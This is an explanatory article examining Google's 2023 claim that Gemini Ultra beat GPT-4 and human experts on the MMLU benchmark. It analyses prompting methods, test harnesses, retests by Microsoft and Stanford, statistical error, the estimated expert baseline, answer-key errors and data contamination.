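# Gemini Ultra's MMLU claim and disputes over benchmark comparisons

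## What Google claimed and how an MMLU score is produced

Gemini Ultra is a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Google announced it on 6 December 2023 as the largest of three models in its new Gemini family, and compared its test results with those of GPT-4, which the rival company OpenAI had released in March. One of the tests was MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, which supplied the headline result. In *Introducing Gemini* (2023), Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, and Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI division, Google DeepMind, gave Ultra's score as 90.0% and called Ultra the first model to outperform human experts on the exam. The comparison figures were 86.4% for GPT-4 and 89.8% for human experts, the second of which was an estimate by the exam's creators.

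A dispute followed over how Google got its score of 90.0%. Google drew 32 reasoned answers from Gemini Ultra for each question and combined them, while OpenAI's 86.4% came from one direct answer per question. Mai and Liang (2024) wrote in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* that Google's pairing of the two scores "was not a controlled comparison". Their Stanford project reruns the exam on many models under the same conditions.

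Google reported that Ultra beat the best published results on 30 of 32 benchmarks, including MMLU. Benchmarks are standard tests that developers use to compare models. According to *Gemini* (2023), the technical report by Google's Gemini Team that accompanied the launch, Ultra led on 10 of 12 tests of text and reasoning and all 20 tests of images, video and speech. It beat GPT-4 only narrowly on some of them, scoring 53.2% against 52.9% on a set of competition mathematics problems and 83.6% against 83.1% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. Ultra finished well behind GPT-4 on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, with 87.8% against 95.3%.

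Outsiders could not check any of this at the time. Google put the mid-sized model, Gemini Pro, into its Bard chatbot on launch day, but Ultra was still going through safety checks. Google promised Ultra to developers and business customers for early the next year, and until then only testers Google selected would have access. Platformer's launch-day report, *Google unveils Gemini*, noted that it was difficult to compare the models with those of rivals without having used them. Even the table Mai and Liang published in May 2024 has results for Gemini 1.0 Pro and GPT-4 but none for Ultra.

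### The exam

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues built MMLU because language models were mastering existing tests within about a year of the tests' release (*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, 2020). Graduate and undergraduate students collected the questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam and the Graduate Record Examination, which American graduate schools use for admission. The subjects range from elementary mathematics to professional law. Each question has four options and one correct answer, so random guessing scores 25%.

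The test set has 14,079 questions according to the paper. The version in common use has 14,042, according to Stanford AIMS's *MMLU*, a page that collects results for 150 models. One percentage point therefore equals about 140 questions.

When MMLU came out, the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9%, and the three smaller versions did no better than chance. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) gives 86.4% for GPT-4, against 70.7% for the best earlier language model from another company, tested under similar conditions.

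An invented question in the style of the exam will serve to show how a score comes about:

> A shop raises the price of a coat by 20% and later cuts the new price by 20%. How does the final price compare with the original?
> (A) It is the same. (B) It is 4% lower. (C) It is 4% higher. (D) It is 20% lower.

The correct answer is B. A coat that cost 100 goes up to 120, and a fifth off 120 leaves 96. Someone answering in a hurry may well pick A.

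### Four ways to get an answer

The exam is usually given with **5-shot prompting**, using five example questions that Hendrycks and colleagues fixed for each subject. The prompt, which is the text given to the model, opens with a line naming the subject, continues with the five examples and their correct letters, then gives the coat question and ends with the word "Answer:". The examples mostly show the model what sort of reply to give, and they do not retrain it. *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, illustrates why the examples are needed with a case in which the most likely next word after the question was "Zygote" rather than one of the four letters.

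**The greedy answer** is the one the model considers most probable. After "Answer:" the model assigns a probability to every possible continuation, and the original test code compares only the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D. If the correct answer is B, and the model gives A 46%, B 41% and the other two letters the rest, the greedy answer is A and the model gets no credit for the question. The procedure isn't random, so asking again would in principle give A again.

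With **chain of thought**, the model writes out its reasoning before choosing a letter. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) got models to do this just by adding worked solutions to the example questions. On the coat question, the model might now write that a price of 100 rises to 120, that 20% of 120 is 24, that 96 remains, and that the answer is B. The model predicts each line from the text before it, so the 96 is already in that text when it predicts the letter. In one of the paper's examples, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when asked directly, but gave the correct answer, 9, when it wrote out its reasoning.

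The benefit depends on the question. Wei and colleagues found that scores on a set of grade-school word problems more than doubled for the largest GPT model and Google's largest PaLM model, while scores on single-step problems barely rose or even fell. MMLU contains both kinds of question. Writing out the steps helps with the coat question, but it is less clear that it helps with a question about which artery supplies a gland, which depends on recalling a fact.

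**Majority vote** means having the model solve the same question many times and taking its most common final answer. The model picks each word partly at random, according to the words' probabilities, instead of always choosing the most likely one, so its solutions differ somewhat. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) proposed this method, which discards the reasoning and counts only the final answers, in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. If 32 attempts at the coat question produce 20 votes for B, 9 for A and 3 for D, the vote returns B, the correct answer, despite the 12 wrong attempts.

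Wang and colleagues reasoned that many sound routes lead to the right answer, whereas mistakes tend to scatter across different wrong ones. The effect of voting can be strong even in the least favourable case, where every wrong attempt lands on the same option. If a single attempt is right 60% of the time, a vote over 32 attempts, with ties settled by a coin toss, is right about 87% of the time. But if a single attempt is right only 40% of the time, the vote under the same conditions is right about 13% of the time. Voting favours the answer the model already gives most often, so it raises a score only where that answer is right more often than not.

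In practice it usually did. With 40 samples per question, Wang and colleagues raised the largest PaLM model's score from 56.5% to 74.4% on the grade-school word problems, and from 85.2% to 88.7% on a set of multiple-choice science questions, which are closer to MMLU's questions. The baseline was the same model, without retraining, using a single greedy chain of thought. The method takes more computation because the model has to write 40 full solutions instead of one.

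Google obtained the 90.0% with a method it named uncertainty-routed chain of thought. The method takes the majority vote if enough of the samples agree, and otherwise uses the greedy answer without any written reasoning.

Two MMLU scores labelled "5-shot" can still differ because of the harness, meaning the software, prompts and tools used to run the test. Hugging Face ran the same models through three harnesses, all 5-shot. Meta's LLaMA-65B scored 63.6% with the original code and 63.7% with Stanford's, but 48.8% with the code then in use at the research group EleutherAI, which compared the probabilities of whole answers instead of single letters. Another model, Falcon-40B, scored 55.8% with the original code, 57.1% with Stanford's and 52.7% with EleutherAI's, so LLaMA was ahead on two harnesses and behind on the third. EleutherAI has since brought its code into line with the original, but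 these results are a reason to compare MMLU scores from different laboratories with some care.

### The four figures

Google's technical report disclosed the difference in method. Its main table of text benchmarks gives two MMLU scores each for Gemini Ultra and GPT-4, and labels uncertainty-routed chain of thought with 32 samples "CoT@32".

| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| CoT@32 | 90.04% | 87.29% (run by Google through OpenAI's API) |
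| 5-shot | 83.7% | 86.4% (as reported by OpenAI) |

Google ran its own tests of GPT-4 through OpenAI's API, the paid interface that lets outside programs use a model, and a footnote dates those tests to November 2023. OpenAI had measured its 86.4% on the base model, before the further training that turns such a model into an assistant. The two GPT-4 figures therefore come from different companies and may not come from the same version of the model.

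The headline compares Gemini Ultra's higher score with GPT-4's lower one, which gives Gemini Ultra a lead of 3.6 points. When both models use CoT@32, the lead shrinks to about 2.75 points. When both use 5-shot prompting, GPT-4 leads by 2.7 points. A later revision of the report, *Gemini* (2023), keeps all four scores.

### What each audience was told

Google's blog post, written for the general public, explained less of this than the technical report. It credits a "new benchmark approach" that lets Gemini "think more carefully before answering difficult questions", with significant improvements over its first impression. That is a fair lay description of chain of thought, but the post doesn't give the size of the improvement, which the report's table puts at more than six points, or specify whether GPT-4 was tested with the same approach.

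Google's product page gave a little more detail. A version that already advertises the successor, Gemini 1.5, lists 90.0% for Gemini Ultra, 89.8% for human experts and 86.4% for GPT-4. It marks the GPT-4 score as 5-shot and reported, and a footnote adds that "evaluations of previous SOTA models use different prompting techniques" (SOTA means state of the art). A specialist would know to look up the details, but most other readers would probably not guess that the choice of technique could change which model scored higher.

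Only the technical report had the full table and an appendix on the new method. In the report's summary, the Gemini Team refers to "human-expert performance", which is slightly more modest than the blog post's claim that Ultra outperformed the experts. But in the body of the report, the team also writes that Ultra was the first model to exceed the experts' 89.8%. That passage again gives the previous best result as 86.4%, without mentioning that GPT-4 had reached 87.29% in Google's own test.

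News coverage spread the short version of Google's claim. Platformer repeated the 90.0% score, the comparison with human experts and the claim about 30 of 32 benchmarks, attributing them to Google, but did not mention prompting. In *Google's Gemini AI launches to the public*, an Associated Press report, Liedtke and O'Brien (2023) wrote that a white paper showed the most capable Gemini outperforming GPT-4 on multiple-choice exams. That is true of the headline comparison and the CoT@32 scores, but false of the 5-shot scores. Reporters had only hours with a long technical document and no access to the model, so it is hard to blame them much.

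A demonstration video that appeared to show Gemini responding to live speech and video also affected how the model was received. The BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better* reports that Google confirmed it had used still frames and typed prompts. Google later unlisted the video after an inquiry by an advertising self-regulator, which did not rule on the merits, according to BBB National Programs' *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video Demonstrating Google Gemini* (2024).

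Google's sentence about MMLU claims that Gemini Ultra was ahead of both GPT-4 and human experts, and the two claims need different evidence. The first depends on which method is fair to apply to both models, and on whether a method that Google developed while testing its own model can be neutral. The second depends on what the 89.8% expert figure measures and on whether a margin of 0.24 points, roughly 34 of 14,042 questions, means anything. A reader could accept the CoT@32 scores as a real lead over GPT-4 and still think the comparison with human experts is worthless.

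## Was Gemini Ultra ahead of GPT-4?

Gemini Ultra beat GPT-4 on MMLU when Google ran both models with its new method, uncertainty-routed chain of thought, but not when both models answered directly or when both used a plain majority vote. Whether Ultra was ahead therefore depends on what the new method does and whether it is a fair way to test a rival's model.

### How the method works

For each question, the method has four steps:

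1. The model writes 32 separate solutions, each ending in a letter.
2. The tester finds the commonest letter and works out what share of the 32 solutions end in it.
3. The tester compares that share with a threshold.
4. If the share is above the threshold, the commonest letter is the answer. Otherwise the tester discards all 32 solutions and takes the greedy answer.

Google chose a separate threshold for each model, picking the value that worked best on MMLU's validation questions, which are not part of the test set. Its appendix on the method doesn't give the values, so these examples use an invented threshold of 60%, meaning at least 20 of the 32 solutions must agree. If 24 solutions (75%) to the coat question end in B, the answer is B, even if the model's greedy answer was A. If 11 solutions to a question about which artery supplies a gland end in C, 9 in A, 7 in B and 5 in D, the largest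 share is 34%, so the model's greedy answer stands, whatever it is.

The two simpler methods are the extreme settings of this one. No share can be above 100%, so a threshold of 100% always gives the greedy answer. With four options, the most common letter gets at least 8 of the 32 votes, or 25%, so any threshold below 25% always gives the majority vote. The threshold that scores best on the validation questions therefore can't score worse there than either simpler method, and it is unlikely to score much worse on the test.

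The reason for the fallback, according to *Gemini*, is that reasoned answers might do worse than direct ones when the model keeps contradicting itself.

### What it did for each model

The same appendix compares the three methods on both models. It states that GPT-4 already had the full gain with voting alone but gives no score, so that entry is approximate.

| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Leader |
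|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy answer | 84.0% | 84.2% | GPT-4 by 0.2 points |
| Majority vote of 32 | 85.0% | about 87.3% | GPT-4 by about 2.3 points |
| Uncertainty-routed, 32 samples | 90.0% | 87.3% | Ultra by 2.7 points |

Ultra led in one setting out of three. Its jump from 85% with plain voting to 90% with routing is odd. Routing uses the vote where the samples agree and the direct (greedy) answer where they disagree. It scored 5 points higher than plain voting, so where the samples disagreed, Ultra's direct answers were right about 700 more times than its votes. Routing also scored 6 points higher than direct answers alone, so where the samples agreed, voting got about 840 more questions right. Ultra's written reasoning therefore helped a great deal when the samples agreed and did a great deal of harm when they didn't.

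GPT-4's scores don't show this pattern. Voting raised its score by about 3 points, and falling back on direct answers when the votes were split added nothing. Either the tuned threshold was so low that the voted answer was nearly always used, or GPT-4's direct answers were no more accurate than its voted answers on the questions where the votes were split.

Google doesn't explain the difference. The models may have been at different stages of training. Google's table marks the scores from a Gemini already trained as an assistant, and the MMLU score is unmarked. GPT-4 as sold through OpenAI's API did have that training, which may have made its reasoning steadier. This is a guess, and the published scores aren't enough to confirm it or rule it out.

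The appendix also weakens a figure that critics of Google relied on, GPT-4's 2.7-point lead on direct answers in the main table. That lead depends on OpenAI's measurement, but in Google's appendix it is 0.2 points, or about 28 questions.

### Google's case

Google was open about the comparison. An archived copy of *Gemini* from launch day has the table with both pairs of scores and the appendix with all three methods, including the two in which Ultra trailed. Google also ran GPT-4 with 32 samples per question, which meant paying a competitor for roughly 450,000 written solutions if it used the whole test set. This gave GPT-4 a higher score than OpenAI had published.

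The matched test was also fair to GPT-4 because the method could hardly give it a lower score than voting or greedy answering alone. Both are special cases of the method, and GPT-4 had its own threshold. GPT-4 scored 87.3%, and no higher in any of the three settings. It is reasonable to compare the models' best results, and on that basis Ultra is clearly ahead.

According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why Are People Bashing Google Gemini if It's Better Than GPT-4?*, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, replied when the criticism started that the technical report had a like-for-like comparison, in which Ultra still led.

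Google also passed up a chance to look better on HellaSwag, a common-sense test where Ultra lost badly to GPT-4. Google trained Ultra for a hundred extra steps on web extracts related to the test's training questions. With one example in the prompt, Ultra then scored 96.0% and GPT-4 scored 92.3%. Google reported this to show how easily training data can sway the benchmark, but kept 87.8%, Ultra's score without the extra training, in its main table.

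### The critics' case

Dean's reply defends the technical report, but most of the criticism was about the headline claim, from which Pichai and Hassabis had omitted GPT-4's score under the same prompting method. The Decoder, a trade publication, pointed out that Ultra led under only one of the two prompting methods in the main table, and that Google had left this off "the big stage". The Algorithmic Bridge was more forgiving. It wrote that people would have overlooked the mismatch had it been the only problem, but that the staged demonstration video led them to assume the worst.

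Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, also suggested, with heavy sarcasm, that Ultra's score of 90.04% looked like a result someone had worked towards, because it was just above both the human-expert figure of 89.8% and the round number 90%. There is no direct evidence for that. Google tuned the threshold on separate questions, which leaves little room to steer the test score to a particular number. A developer has more room in choosing the method, since it can try several on its own model and publish the highest score. Google devised the method used here, and it happened to repair a weakness that Ultra had and GPT-4 didn't.

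Mowshowitz also wished that users could turn on the 32-sample mode themselves, which they couldn't. Chatbot users get one reply to each question, so even a perfectly matched CoT@32 comparison would test the models in a way that hardly anyone could use them. The same complaint applies less strongly to the direct-answer scores, because people don't usually put five solved examples before a question.

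Other rows of Google's tables also mix methods. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, Ultra's 94.4% came from a majority vote over 32 samples. GPT-4's 92.0% is labeled as 5-shot chain of thought plus supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example answers. *Gemini* contradicts its own table by saying that both scores used "the same prompting technique". On DROP, a reading-comprehension test, Ultra scored 82.4 with a varying number of examples in the prompt, and GPT-4 scored 80.9 with three.

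On MMMU, a set of college-level questions about images, the technical report's introduction claims that Ultra leads GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that reads images, by more than 5 points. That claim compares Ultra's majority-vote score of 62.4% with the 56.8% GPT-4V scored in a single attempt. Ultra scored 59.4% in a single attempt, a lead of 2.6 points, and Pichai and Hassabis gave the public this fairer figure. Some mismatched comparisons put Google at a disadvantage, because several of the earlier records on image tests belonged to models trained specifically for those tests, which Ultra was not.

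In *Gemini vs. GPT4*, a post on Hugging Face's discussion forum, patrickvonplaten listed four tests with comparable set-ups. Ultra was ahead by half a point or less on two of them and well behind on the other two, MMLU and HellaSwag, so he concluded that it was "not really" better. His list is a little harsh on Ultra because it leaves out the matched CoT@32 scores and HumanEval, a programming test on which neither model was given any examples and Ultra led by 74.4% to 67.0%.

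Mowshowitz averaged the eight tests that also had a GPT-3.5 score and got 80.1 for Ultra and 79.05 for GPT-4, using the CoT@32 scores for MMLU. With the 5-shot scores, Ultra still leads by 79.3 to 78.9. The average is crude and includes the GSM8K and DROP mismatches, but it suggests that the two models were nearly equal overall with either MMLU method.

### GPT-4 with better prompting

Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, reported that GPT-4 scored higher than Gemini Ultra on the full MMLU benchmark when prompted with Medprompt. Microsoft researchers had recently published Medprompt, a combination of prompting techniques developed for medical questions. MSPoweruser's *Microsoft proves that GPT-4 can beat Google Gemini Ultra* dates the result to the week after Google's launch.

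Microsoft's *Steering at the Frontier* reports that GPT-4's MMLU score rose in stages. Medprompt scored 89.1% with five calls to the model per question and 89.56% with 20. The researchers then added a set of simpler prompts and a procedure that used GPT-4's confidence in the candidate answers to choose a final one. This version, Medprompt+, scored 90.10%, 0.06 points above Ultra. Microsoft acknowledged that Google's team had used a related way of combining complex and simple queries, and said its own whole effort took "just a couple of days".

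So GPT-4 could score higher than the 87.29% it got in Google's matched test. That test used Google's method, and GPT-4 scored almost 3 points higher with a different one. Part of the gain may be due to the model, since Microsoft used the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and Google doesn't specify which version it tested.

The result doesn't show that GPT-4 was ahead of Ultra, because Microsoft never ran Ultra with Medprompt+, which might have raised its score too. Medprompt+ also needed confidence scores that OpenAI's public API did not yet provide, so outsiders couldn't have repeated the test at the time. Like Google, Microsoft also compared scores obtained by different methods. Its table compares GPT-4 using Medprompt+ with Ultra using CoT@32 and, on competition mathematics, GPT-4 given no examples with Ultra given four. Its chart attributes OpenAI's 86.4%, a score from March, to the November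 model. Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* criticises OpenAI for a similar practice at the launch of GPT-4o in 2024, when it compared that model's chain-of-thought score on MMLU with scores other models had got under different conditions.

### GPT-4 with standard prompting

The opposite approach is to give every model the same plain prompt. Mai and Liang did this in 2024 for 25 models, using HELM, Stanford's open-source testing software. Each model was given the same five examples per subject and had to answer every question in the test set with a letter. Mai and Liang made small exceptions for Anthropic's Claude models, some of which required a different prompt format or replied in full sentences unless told not to.

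Stanford's score for GPT-4 was 82.4%, 4 points below OpenAI's figure. For 18 of the 25 models, Stanford's score was within 2 points of the developer's. The largest difference was 5.0 points, for Claude 2.1, but this may also reflect different methods, because Google's table lists the developer's 78.5% figure as a chain-of-thought score for Claude 2.

The differences were systematic. All eight models offered only as a service, including GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, scored 1.4 to 5.0 points lower in Stanford's test than their developers had reported. Among the 17 models that anyone can download, 13 scored slightly higher than reported. Mai and Liang note that OpenAI tested an internal version of GPT-4 that outsiders can't use, and many developers don't publish their full prompts, so the lower scores needn't mean that companies inflated their results. But GPT-4's 5-shot lead over Ultra depends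 on a score that outsiders couldn't reproduce with a standard set-up.

Stanford's 82.4% for GPT-4 and Google's 83.7% for Ultra don't establish that Ultra was ahead, because comparing them again mixes scores from different testers. Gemini 1.0 Pro scored 1.8 points lower when Stanford retested it, and the same drop would put Ultra at 81.9%, roughly level with GPT-4. Retests of Gemini Pro also gave different scores. *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* (2023), an early outside comparison, put it at 65.22%, compared with 70.0% from Stanford and 71.8% from Google.

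Neither Microsoft nor Stanford checked Ultra's 90.04% score. Anyone trying to reproduce it would need to get access to the version Google tested and tune a threshold from scratch.

### Which gaps are larger than chance

A score also depends on which questions are on the test. If the questions are a random draw from a large pool of similar ones, and a model gets a fraction *p* of the pool right, its score on *n* questions has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a score of 90% on 14,042 questions, that is √(0.9 × 0.1/14,042), or about 0.25 percentage points.

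The standard error of the gap between two models combines the standard errors of their scores. Squaring those two errors, adding them and taking the square root gives about 0.35 to 0.45 points for these scores. By the usual rule of thumb, a gap should be at least twice its standard error to be taken seriously.

| Comparison | Gap in points | Gap divided by its standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Ultra over GPT-4, CoT@32 | 2.75 | 7 |
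| GPT-4 over Ultra, 5-shot, main table | 2.7 | 6 |
| GPT-4 over Ultra, majority vote | about 2.3 | about 6 |
| GPT-4 over Ultra, greedy, Google's appendix | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4 with Medprompt+ over Ultra with CoT@32 | 0.06 | 0.2 |

The calculation treats the two scores as independent, but both models answered the same questions and tend to miss the same ones, so the true error of a gap is probably somewhat smaller. That makes the gaps in the top three rows more convincing. The bottom two rows are ties, and Microsoft's "record" is a lead of about eight questions.

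Differences in test method are a bigger concern here than chance. Ultra leads with CoT@32 and GPT-4 leads with majority voting, and both leads are far too large to be luck. GPT-4's 5-shot score also differed by 4 points between OpenAI's test and Stanford's, which is more than any gap in the table.

### A model, or a model plus a method

People who accept all of these numbers can still disagree about which model was ahead, because they want an MMLU score to measure different things. Someone who wants it to measure the model itself will prefer direct answers, with as little help as possible. By that standard, GPT-4 was ahead of Ultra according to OpenAI's figure and level with it according to Google's. But testing any model requires a prompt and software, and Stanford's results show how much even plain set-ups can differ.

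If the score is meant to show what a model can do with a good method, each company should be free to use the method that works best for its model. Researchers have often kept records this way, and it is the most charitable reading of Google's headline, since 90.0% was higher than the previous best published score of 86.4%. By this standard, Ultra was ahead on launch day, and GPT-4 caught up about a week later. But a score obtained this way is partly due to the method, and Google's announcement credited the model.

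## Did Gemini Ultra outperform human experts?

MMLU's creators estimated that human experts would score 89.8%, but they did not give the test to a group of experts to get that figure. Google's claim that Ultra outperformed human experts therefore depends on how good the estimate is and how far Ultra's score was above it.

### How the exam's creators arrived at 89.8%

Some of MMLU's questions come from real exams, and for these Hendrycks and colleagues used the accuracy of a test-taker at the 95th percentile. On the US medical licensing exam, the source of MMLU's professional medicine questions, that was around 87%. Those questions make up only 272 of the 14,042 in the test, or about 2%. Where they had no such exam data, they made "an educated guess". Their combined figure was approximately 89.8%, and they gave no margin of error.

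The people who did answer MMLU questions for the study were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They weren't specialists in the subjects and scored 34.5%, not far above the 25% that guessing would give.

The 89.8% therefore describes an imaginary person who is a top candidate in all 57 subjects. A doctor who did very well in the licensing exam would presumably lose a lot of marks on US law and abstract algebra, so a model that reaches 89.8% has a breadth of knowledge that no human expert has. But the score is also a lower bar than the word "expert" suggests. People who sit licensing and entrance exams are mostly students and trainees, and one in twenty of them scored above the 95th percentile. Fourteen of the 57 subjects are high-school subjects, where "expert" means a very good pupil.

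### A lead of 34 questions

Google had good reasons to use this figure. It was the benchmark's own expert baseline and had been public for three years, and *Gemini* attributes it to the benchmark's authors. No one had reported a model scoring above it.

The complaint about mismatched prompting is also weaker here than in the comparison with GPT-4. People sitting an exam think before they answer and often work things out on paper, so it seems reasonable to let the model write out its reasoning too. Voting among the model's answers is harder to justify. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) reports that on most tasks in SuperGLUE, an older set of language tests, the human score was itself a majority vote among several people. MMLU's human baseline comes from candidates working alone, and five top candidates voting on each medical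 question would probably beat 87%.

The bigger problem is that Ultra scored only 0.24 points above the estimated human expert score. That is about one standard error of Ultra's own score, even if we treat the human estimate as exact, which it can't be. If Hendrycks and colleagues had to guess expert accuracy for half of the questions, and their guesses were half a point too low on average, the true human score would be just above Ultra's. Ultra also beat the human estimate only with uncertainty-routed chain of thought. It fell about 6 points short with 5-shot prompting and 5 points short with a plain majority vote.

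The estimate of expert performance was good enough for its original purpose. In 2020 the best GPT-3 model scored 46 points below it, so an error of two or three points would have made no difference. But the estimate is too imprecise to settle a gap of a quarter of a point. At most, the scores show that Ultra, with Google's best method, did about as well as a rough estimate for top exam candidates.

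### Errors in the exam

MMLU's answer key is sometimes wrong. The YouTube channel AI Explained pointed out several mistakes in 2023, while reporting a score of 89.0% with its own prompting framework. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, then checked the exam systematically. Fourteen experts reviewed 5,700 questions, 100 chosen at random from each subject, and the result is a re-annotated set called MMLU-Redux. For each question, the reviewers asked:

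1. Are the question and the options clear?
2. Is exactly one option correct?
3. Does that option match MMLU's key?

They looked for the question's original source, and failing that for evidence in textbooks or on official websites.

Gema and colleagues estimate that 6.49% of MMLU's questions, or about 900, contain an error. Virology was the worst subject, with errors in 57 of the 100 questions reviewed, including 33 where the answer key was wrong. The key's answer to a question on preventing future Ebola outbreaks is to send European and American army teams into West Africa. Logical fallacies had 26 errors and college chemistry 25, while nine subjects had none. Professional law had 18, but it accounts for about 30% of the estimated total because it is by far the largest subject.

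Whether a question has an error is partly a matter of judgement. Agreement among three reviewers ranged from 0.64 to 1.0 depending on the subject, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.67 for virology and 0.95 for college chemistry, so the 57% error rate for virology is less certain than the rate for college chemistry.

The errors can change how models rank, although the evidence is weaker than it looks. Gema and colleagues report that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th place to first in virology once they removed the faulty questions, but the 16th place comes from a longer leaderboard. Among the ten models they compared, it rose from eighth to a four-way tie for first, and all ten got between 37 and 40 of the 43 sound questions right. Removing questions can't explain some of the other changes. GPT-4 dropped from 91% to 43% in human sexuality, but only 17 of the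 100 questions were faulty, and removing them could not have lowered its score below about 85%.

The breakdown of errors can be used to estimate what a flawless test-taker would score. They would always lose the mark when the key is wrong. If no option is correct, they would have to guess, and if two are correct, they would have an even chance of picking the one in the key. On unclear questions, they might always work out what the examiner meant or always have to guess.

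| Kind of error | Share of questions | Chance of matching the key | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer in the key | 1.42% | 0% | 1.4 |
| No correct option | 0.62% | 25% | 0.5 |
| More than one correct option | 1.54% | 50% | 0.8 |
| Unclear question or options | 2.91% | 25% to 100% | 0 to 2.2 |

The total loss is between 2.7 and 4.8 points, so a perfect test-taker would score about 95% to 97%.

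MMLU's errors help Google's case because they lowered Ultra's score, while the real exam candidates behind the 89.8% answered official exam papers, which presumably had better answer keys. By the same arithmetic, someone who gets 89.8% of sound questions right would score about 86% to 88% on MMLU as published. Ultra's 90.04% is above that range, but its 83.7% with 5-shot prompting is below it.

### Had the model seen the questions?

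Contamination could have raised Ultra's score. MMLU's questions come from free websites, and language models learn from text collected from the web. A model that has seen a question with its answer may recall the answer instead of working it out.

In Google's HellaSwag experiment, a hundred extra training steps on web extracts raised Ultra's score by about 8 points and Gemini Pro's from 84.7% to 89.6%. The extracts corresponded to HellaSwag's training questions, which are separate from the questions Google used to measure the scores. So a model can gain from brief exposure to related text without having seen the test itself. The comparison is inexact because the higher scores came from prompts with one example and the lower ones from prompts with ten.

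Google searched its training data for test questions and removed what it found. It also left out results on some tests, including LAMBADA, after an analysis found problems with leaked data. But deleting exact questions may leave related pages in the training data, and the HellaSwag result suggests that those pages can affect scores.

Suppose Ultra would have got 90% of any leaked questions right anyway, and seeing them raised that to 100%. Every ten leaked questions would then add one correct answer, so its 34-question lead over the human line would require about 340 leaked questions, or 2.4% of the test. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* estimates that about 0.6% of MMLU was in GPT-4's training data. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, searched the web for 513 MMLU questions and found 13.8% of them, at least in part, along with the correct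 answer. Neither figure is about Ultra, and a question on the web in 2026 may not have been in a training set in 2023, but 2.4% is well within the range they suggest.

Another approach is to write a new test that models can't have seen. Microsoft researchers did this with a closed set of 10,000 questions, reworded and with the options shuffled. *MMLU-CF* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 73.4% on it, compared with 88.0% on MMLU. The whole drop can't be attributed to memorisation, because the researchers deliberately chose harder questions and often replaced an option with "None of the other choices". The drops for other large and medium-sized models ranged from about 11 to 19 points. This variation is weak evidence that difficulty wasn't the only cause, since the drops might otherwise have been more similar.

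Gema and colleagues noticed another possible sign of memorisation. In professional law and formal logic, some models matched the answer key at least as often on faulty questions as on sound ones. However, most of the faulty questions in those two subjects had more than one correct option, so a model could often match the key without memorising it.

### What a sound human baseline needs

A human baseline is the score that people get on a test, for comparison with a model's. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers who use one to state:

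- how many people took part, their qualifications and how the testers recruited them
- their scores, with a measure of uncertainty and a reason for the choice of statistic
- any important differences between the test the people took and the one the model took

MMLU's 89.8% figure for expert performance meets hardly any of the 2025 standard. It would be unfair to hold a rough estimate from 2020 to that standard, but Google based a headline about outperforming experts on it.

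Google DeepMind's own researchers have since proposed stricter rules for comparing models with people. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) want a large sample of people to do the same tasks as the model, with the same instructions, examples, answer format and tools. The questions should ideally be private, and an independent party should audit the tasks and results. The 2023 claim would fail nearly all of these requirements. However, the proposed sample consists of ordinary adults with at least a secondary education, so it would not measure expert performance.

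Human scores can be unreliable even when real people take the test. Declerck and colleagues found that on most SuperGLUE tasks, people answered only a small part of the test, in one case 3%, while models answered all of it. Pay on one task averaged $3.60 an hour, which probably didn't encourage careful work.

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) offers a better comparison. Language models averaged 81.4%, while 171 neuroscience experts who had passed checks on their expertise and engagement averaged 63.4%. Counting only answers from people in the top fifth for self-rated expertise on a question raised the human score to 66.2%. The remaining gap of about 15 points is hard to attribute to a flawed human baseline.

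*SciPredict* (2026), which tests predictions of experimental results, used experts who had not helped build it and gave them questions in their own fields. *TasteVal* (2026), which measures judgement in designing experiments, went further. It paid 24 experienced researchers to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours, then gave them the same time limit, computing budget and AI coding assistant as the models. At least two people attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. This favours the humans slightly, but readers know which human result the models are compared with.

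### MMLU today

Leading models now routinely score above 90% on MMLU. The practical ceiling is perhaps 95% to 97%, so the exam is now of little use for distinguishing between them.

The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) cite these scores as a reason for creating a harder test, Humanity's Last Exam, in a *Nature* article of January 2026, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Dan Hendrycks, MMLU's lead author, is one of the organisers. Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed to the test's 2,500 public questions, and the organisers kept a further set private to check for overfitting. The organisers first tried each proposed question on several leading models and rejected any the models could answer. More than 70,000 attempts yielded about 13,000 questions for human review.

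GPT-4o scored 2.7% on the finished exam, and GPT-5, the best model in the article, scored 25.3%. Newer models have since replaced both. The article acknowledges that the low scores are partly due to how the questions were selected, so they don't measure the gap between models and experts. Like MMLU's imaginary candidate, the exam combines the knowledge of many specialists, and no single person could be expected to do well across it.

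Harder tests can also quickly become too easy for models. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests models independently, dropped the science test GPQA Diamond from its main index because models had saturated it.

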